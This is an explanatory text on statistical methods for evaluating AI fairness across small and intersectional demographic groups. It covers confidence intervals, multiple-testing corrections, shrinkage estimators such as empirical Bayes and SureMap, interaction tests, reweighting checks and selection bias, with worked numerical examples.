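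Bootstrap intervals need a second correction because resampling adds chance variation to data that already contain some. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much. They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people that all had the same true accuracy. Across 1,000 simulations, neither the ordinary 95% intervals nor the intervals with a single correction ever contained the true variance, while the "double-corrected" intervals contained it 99.7% of the time. When the groups' true accuracies differed, the ordinary intervals contained the true variance 15.4% of the time and the double-corrected ones 94.9%.

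They also trained a model to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The ordinary intervals indicated definite differences by race and by age in the share of high earners the model identified. After the double correction, the intervals included zero.

The corrected variance doesn't show which group is badly served, and an interval that includes zero may also include large differences. Still, the corrected variance is a useful check on Fairlearn's intervals for `difference`, which are not corrected in this way. `difference` is the highest result minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and an interval entirely above zero is no evidence of a real gap. The label-shuffling test that Nachesa and colleagues used on their animated faces avoids this problem because chance also inflates the gaps in the shuffled data.

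Testing each group separately makes at least one false alarm more likely. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. If an evaluator runs 32 independent tests and no group really differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces the chance of finding at least one false gap to 5% or less. It uses the p-value of each comparison, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% ÷ 32, or about 0.16%, the next with 5% ÷ 31, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With the correction, the evaluator will miss more real gaps, especially in small groups.

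### What evaluators do with small groups

Many evaluators leave small groups out. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, which governs audits of software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion, covers selection rates rather than errors. Auditors must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify this and still publish the category's size and selection rate.

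The city's own example shows why an auditor might want to. The software selects seven of the 17 Native American women among 2,571 applicants, giving them an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90, above 0.8, a common benchmark in such audits.

But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the rule lets an auditor exclude a group of 1,900 people, which is enough for a precise estimate. Another of the city's examples has only 168 applicants, so two groups with four people each are above 2% and the auditor has to calculate their ratios. A minimum number of people, or a maximum width for the confidence interval, would be a better test.

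The exclusions also fall on particular communities. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reported that auditors were using the 2% provision to leave groups out, and recommended abolishing it. In their census table for the city, eight of the sixteen combinations of race and sex fall below 2%. These eight contain about 346,000 people, including all non-Hispanic people who are Native American, Pacific Islander or of two or more races. The applicants in a given audit may have a different mix. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) makes the more modest proposal that auditors state their rule for keeping or dropping groups.

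Merging small groups into an "other" category keeps their members in the table, but the merged score can hide poor performance for one of those groups, just as an overall score can. Even when the merged score is low, it is hard to act on. In Fairlearn's loan example, which reduces race to Black, white and other, women in the "other" category have the lowest score on the metric that combines precision and recall. A developer who got this result for a real product would not know which women to recruit for further tests.

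Collecting more data solves the problem directly, and a standard formula gives the number of people needed. Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a difference between error rates of 20% and 30% at the 5% level, with 80% power, meaning that the test would find a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

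Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% would take nearly four times as many, about 1,090. If the evaluator tests 32 groups and has to meet the strictest Holm–Bonferroni threshold, the 290 rises to about 590. For false negative rates, these figures are the number of true cases needed, not the total number of people.

Enlarging the whole sample is an inefficient way to include enough people from small groups. At six Hispanic women over 80 per 5,000 patients, the hospital would need about 240,000 patients to include 290 of them. It would do better to seek out people from the small groups, although some groups may not have enough patients nearby.

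An evaluator who cannot collect more data can at least use intervals designed for small samples. The medical imaging toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) uses the Wilson interval for accuracy and similar rates. This interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. For no errors in six people, the Wilson interval is 0% to 39%, which reflects the uncertainty much better than the bootstrap's 0% to 0%. For one error in six, it is 3% to 56%. For AUROC, which measures how well a model's scores rank sick patients above healthy ones, the toolbox uses Newcombe's method when a group has 50 or fewer people.

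The toolbox also applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction and limits the number of tests by comparing each group only with its "complementary" group, which differs on every characteristic. The complement of women under 25 is everyone who is not female and is 25 or older. A serious drawback is that these tests can miss large disparities. In the earlier toy example, younger women and older men both had a 30% error rate and everyone else had 2%. The test would compare younger women only with older men and find no difference, although the separate results for each group would still show the pattern.

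None of these methods can give a precise result for a group of six people, so the evaluator also has to report clearly that the result is imprecise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an experiment that planted the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs with five people and 95% of runs with 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant result as unresolved, and publishing its size, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected. If there is reason to suspect harm to a group too small to test, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how the organisation has treated that group in the past.

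## Estimating results for very small groups and explaining the gaps

Six patients are too few to estimate their group's error rate precisely, but an evaluator who has tested 5,000 patients in total can also use the other results. If the error rates in the larger groups all lie between 15% and 25%, a rate of 50% in a group of six is more likely to be due to chance than to a real failure. Shrinkage uses this information by moving a group's noisy estimate towards a value supported by more data, such as the overall average.

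### Shrinkage towards the average

The empirical Bayes method assumes that the groups' true error rates vary around an average, and calculates how far to move each estimate:

estimate = average + [*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*n*)] × (group result − average)

Here *t* is the standard deviation of the true group rates, *s*² is the variance of a single observation and *n* is the number of people in the group. The fraction in square brackets is how much of the group's distance from the average remains in the estimate. It is close to 1 for a large group and close to 0 for a tiny one.

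Suppose the average error rate is 20% and *t* is 0.05, or five percentage points. Each patient's result is either an error or not, so *s*² is about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| People in group | Observed error rate | Share of distance kept | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 64 | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| 620 | 30% | 91% | 29% |

The evaluator has to estimate *t* from the data. Herlihy and colleagues take the variance among the measured group results and subtract the part that chance would produce, much as Lum and colleagues did to correct their measure of gaps. If nothing is left, *t* is zero and every group gets the same estimate.

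Shrunk estimates are biased, but they are usually closer to the truth. If the true error rate in the group of six were 25%, the standard estimate would typically be off by about 18 percentage points and the shrunk one by about 5. The shrunk estimate is more accurate on average until the true rate reaches about 42%, and less accurate above that.

### Structured regression

Moving Hispanic women over 80 towards the average for all patients ignores what the evaluator has learned from the other women over 80. Herlihy and colleagues' main proposal, structured regression, uses these related groups. It builds each group's estimate from several parts:

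estimate = baseline + gender effect + age effect + race or ethnicity effect + effect of the exact combination

For the 32 groups in Herlihy and colleagues' diabetes data, the regression uses 42 indicators (yes-or-no variables): two for gender, four for age band, four for race or ethnicity, and 32 for the combinations. The regression can also include other explanatory features, and they added seven, such as the group's average number of hospital stays in the previous year.

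Herlihy and colleagues fit the effects with a weighted lasso, which minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the squared difference between each group's fitted estimate and its standard estimate, divided by the squared standard error so that precise results count for more. The second is a penalty, λ times the total absolute size of all the effects. When λ is zero, the combination effects reproduce the standard estimates exactly, and when it is very large, all the effects are zero and every group gets the same estimate. In between, the lasso sets only the weakest effects to zero. Hispanic women over 80 will then usually have no combination effect of their own, so their estimate will rely on effects fitted to data from many more patients. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression to nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest.

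If each group's weight were based on its own standard error, a group of six with no errors would get infinite weight, because its estimated standard error is zero. Herlihy and colleagues therefore estimate one pooled variance from all the groups and divide it by each group's size. Using the pooled variance also improves the confidence intervals of standard estimates. In their tests, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals based on each group's own variance, or on bootstrapping within the group, contained it much less often.

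To test the whole method, the researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from them. They compared estimates of six metrics, including accuracy and the false negative rate, for a simple model that predicted readmission. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and an older shrinkage formula called James–Stein were all much more accurate than standard estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best on these small groups, and empirical Bayes did slightly better on larger ones.

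Structured regression also produced confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, and they still contained the true value about as often as they should. Another regression method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often. A 20% reduction is useful but modest, equivalent to testing 56% more people, or about nine people instead of six.

### Borrowing from other users of the same model

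*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method that shares information between groups differently. It starts from a prior, an assumption about how the true group rates vary. When groups are defined by sex and age, the prior treats each group's rate as the sum of a shift common to everyone, an effect shared by people of the same sex, an effect shared by people in the same age band, and an effect unique to the combination. Each kind of effect has its own spread. If the age effects have a large spread and the sex effects a small one, a small group's estimate moves mainly towards the results of other groups of the same age.

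SureMap has to set these spreads without holding back data for testing, because a group with six members has too little to spare. It uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula from classical statistics that calculates the expected error of a set of estimates from the same data that produced them. Apart from a constant, the formula adds two terms. The first is the squared distance between the new estimates and the standard ones, and the second is twice the amount by which the new estimates still respond to noise in the data. More shrinkage increases the first term and reduces the second, and SureMap looks for the spreads that minimize the total.

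It can also use results from other organisations that have bought the same model. Each organisation shares only its group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance, not individual records. A clinic that tested the dictation tool on three nurses with a Nigerian accent could learn from other clinics' results, even if its own wards were noisier.

Khodak and colleagues tried this with US census data. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then used a tenth of the full data to estimate its error rates by race, sex and age in the 49 other states and Puerto Rico. In a typical state, sharing summaries halved the average error of the estimates compared with the standard approach, though the estimates got worse in two of the 50 places. Using data from just one other organisation also improved the estimates.

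Without shared data, SureMap clearly outperformed competing methods on two of three tasks and roughly matched a James–Stein formula on the third, a speech task. Most of its advantage came from the common shift and the single-factor effects. Adding effects for pairs of characteristics made the estimates slightly worse when there were no shared data.

Shrinkage helps less when groups truly differ a lot. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated how accurately Microsoft's language model phi-4 answered 34 types of question, from a sample of about 27 questions per type. Shrinking the results towards their average barely improved on standard estimates, probably because some types were far harder than others. The typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 points when they added data on how earlier models had done on the same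 questions and on which types belonged to the same benchmark. For groups of people, the equivalent would be information that predicts performance, such as the noise level in each recording.

### Whether shrinkage hides real gaps

One objection to shrinkage is that it makes results for badly served groups look better than they are. Suppose the system in the empirical Bayes example failed all six people in the small group. The estimated failure rate would be 27%, and the method's 95% range would end at 36%. The method assumes, based on the larger groups, that true rates are rarely far from 20%, and six results are too few to outweigh that assumption. If this group's true rate is much higher, the evaluator will miss it.

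Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that SureMap's estimates lean towards "less disparity" and could lead to "overly optimistic conclusions about fairness". They say it is extremely important to look at confidence intervals as well as the estimates. Ordinary intervals ignore the bias and are too narrow, so Khodak and colleagues suggest using methods designed for regression. Herlihy and colleagues use one that refits the model with a looser penalty and applies a bootstrap to the result.

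Better intervals don't fully answer the objection, because their reported success rate is an average over groups. Intervals that always contained the true value for 31 groups and never did for the remaining one would have 97% coverage.

Standard estimates have the opposite fault, because chance exaggerates the apparent differences between groups. It seems best to publish both the standard and shrunk estimates, with the group's size. For three errors in six people, the standard estimate is 50%, with a Wilson interval of 19% to 81%, and the shrunk estimate is 23%. The evaluator should conclude that more people from that group need to be tested, but a reader who sees only one of these figures could be alarmed or reassured instead.

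### Testing for harm specific to a combination

A system might serve Black women badly only because it serves women badly and Black people badly, or there might be a further problem that affects Black women in particular. In Gender Shades, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0% for lighter-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 6.0% for darker-skinned men. If the two disadvantages added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would have been 7.7%. It was 20.8%, so the other 13.1 points came from the combination of gender and skin type.

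To test for such an excess, called an interaction, Herlihy and colleagues fit one regression with only single-factor effects and another that adds combination effects. They then use an F-test to check whether the larger regression fits better than chance would explain. An interaction suggests that developers need to collect more training examples from the intersectional group itself.

Herlihy and colleagues applied the test to data that Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020. The data contain 4,282 snippets of speech from 105 Black and white speakers, along with the word error rates of five commercial speech recognisers from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. When Herlihy and colleagues treated every snippet as independent, they found evidence of an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001. When they first averaged each speaker's snippets, that evidence disappeared,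 though race and gender still had clear separate effects.

The analysis by speaker is more trustworthy. Each person contributed about 41 snippets on average, and a recogniser that does badly on someone's voice in one snippet will probably do badly in the next. Treating more than 4,000 snippets from 105 people as independent therefore overstates the amount of evidence. Herlihy and colleagues add that an interaction may still exist, since 105 speakers may be too few to detect it.

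The test can also give false positives. Herlihy and colleagues tried it on four artificial datasets, and it detected the one real interaction between age and race. But it also indicated an interaction in one of the other three datasets, where results depended only on how many diagnoses a patient had.

The same method can show whether other factors account for a gap. In the diabetes data, group differences in accuracy and false positive rates remained after the regression included the patients' clinical features. The test found no differences in false negative rates, but the intervals were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues attributed this to the sample size and did not conclude that the groups were equally well served.

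### Why the best possible system can have a gap

Even a gap that is certainly real doesn't prove that developers could have built a fairer system from the same data. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) found that the best predictor anyone could make from the available information will generally perform unequally whenever the groups' cases differ.

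Imagine software that looks for a disease in eye photographs. Some photographs are clear, and the best possible software gets 95% of them right. Others are ambiguous: among patients whose photographs look just like these, 70% have the disease and 30% don't. The software has to give the same answer for identical photographs, so it can do no better than 70%. These accuracies are the same in both groups, but the groups have different shares of clear cases:

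| | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% |

The gap is ten points, and more training on similar photographs could not remove it without making the software worse for group A.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a second comparison to the usual one. The evaluator reweights everyone's results to match one group's mix of cases, then compares the reweighted result with that group's actual result. If the two groups are the same size, 60% of all cases are clear. To match group B, each clear case gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 and each ambiguous case a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The reweighted accuracy for everyone is 80%, the same as group B's actual accuracy, so the mix of cases explains the whole gap.

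Real data rarely come sorted into clear and ambiguous cases, so the evaluator has to decide what to match:

| What the evaluator matches | When the gap should disappear, if the model does not use group membership |
|---|---|
| Input features, such as age and occupation | The features have the same relationship to the outcome in every group |
| True outcome, such as having the disease | Groups differ only in how common the outcome is |
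| The model's risk score | A given score means the same risk in every group |

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census data from California, divided by race and ethnicity. When the task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, matching the input features explained much of the difference in performance. For predicting who had public health insurance, matching generally did not explain the differences, and adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group. The relationship between the other features and insurance coverage apparently differed from group to group.

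### When reweighting misleads

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass this check. Suppose a developer trained the eye software on too few ambiguous photographs, so it gets only 50% of such cases right instead of 70%. Its accuracy is then 86% for group A and 68% for group B. Reweighting still removes the entire 18-point gap, because the software is equally bad at ambiguous cases in both groups. But better training would have cut the gap to 10 points. The developer may have had too few ambiguous photographs because group B was scarce in the training data.

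The check can also pass trivially when the input features nearly reveal which group a person belongs to, because hardly anyone in the other groups is comparable. Reweighting then gives nearly all the weight to the group's own members, so the group's result is compared mostly with itself. This is a serious limitation for speech, since a recording usually reveals the speaker's accent.

Two methods from 2026 try to tell whether poor results for a group come from a flawed model or from cases that are hard to predict. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) checks whether the model does worse than its own risk scores imply or the group's members have such similar risks that they are hard to tell apart. *FairTree* (2026) splits a gap into bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction, and variance, meaning errors that scatter widely. Both could help a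 developer find the fault. But comparing a model with its own scores probably wouldn't reveal how little it had learned if it gave every patient the same average risk, because it would do exactly as well as those scores implied.

Selection bias is harder to deal with, because the people in the data may not represent the people the system will serve. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease. The hospital's records include 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but only 50% of the sick people in one group and 25% in the other, perhaps because many of them never see a doctor. (Pfohl and colleagues used these inclusion rates in a simulation.) The disease then appears in about 14% of the records for the first group and 7% for the second. A model that matched the records perfectly would underestimate the risk in both groups, and by more in the second, but testing it on the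 same records would not reveal this error.

Collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal selection bias. Kawano and colleagues simulated this bias with ratings of chatbot conversations by making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. As the sample grew, the error in average satisfaction persisted while the confidence intervals shrank around the wrong values. To correct for selection bias, an evaluator has to know or assume how people came to be in the data, and can't confirm that assumption from the data alone.

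### Why an explained gap still matters

In the original eye example, the software makes 20 errors per 100 patients in group B and 10 in group A. The ten extra patients in group B get a wrong result whether the cause is a poor model or an ambiguous photograph, so the gap is still a quality-of-service harm. Similarly, Herlihy and colleagues write that poor audio may explain why a speech recognition system transcribes one group badly, but this "does not lessen the harm".

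The explanation does help to find a remedy. If group B's photographs are ambiguous because its clinics have old cameras, the hospital could buy new ones. If the disease looks different in group B, doctors might need another test. Even if no software could do better with the present photographs, the hospital can still consider changes like these, and it may have reason not to rely on the software for group B at all.

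Forcing equal accuracy with the same photographs would be a poor remedy. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that when some errors in a group are unavoidable, requiring equal error rates limits how low the overall error rate can be. In this example, the best possible software has an overall error rate of 15%, but if both groups had the same error rate, the overall rate could not be below 20%. The only way to equalize the rates would be to make the software worse for group A without helping anyone in group B.

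A developer who reports that an update has narrowed a gap should therefore publish each group's results before and after. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) recommends this and shows that chance can distort the comparison. In one example, the old model detects 50% of true cases in both groups, and the new one detects 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by five points. With 2,000 true cases from the first group and 500 from the second, an audit would on average report growth of only three points, because chance makes the old model's gap of zero look like two points. Averaging ten such audits would reduce the random variation but still understate the growth by about two points.
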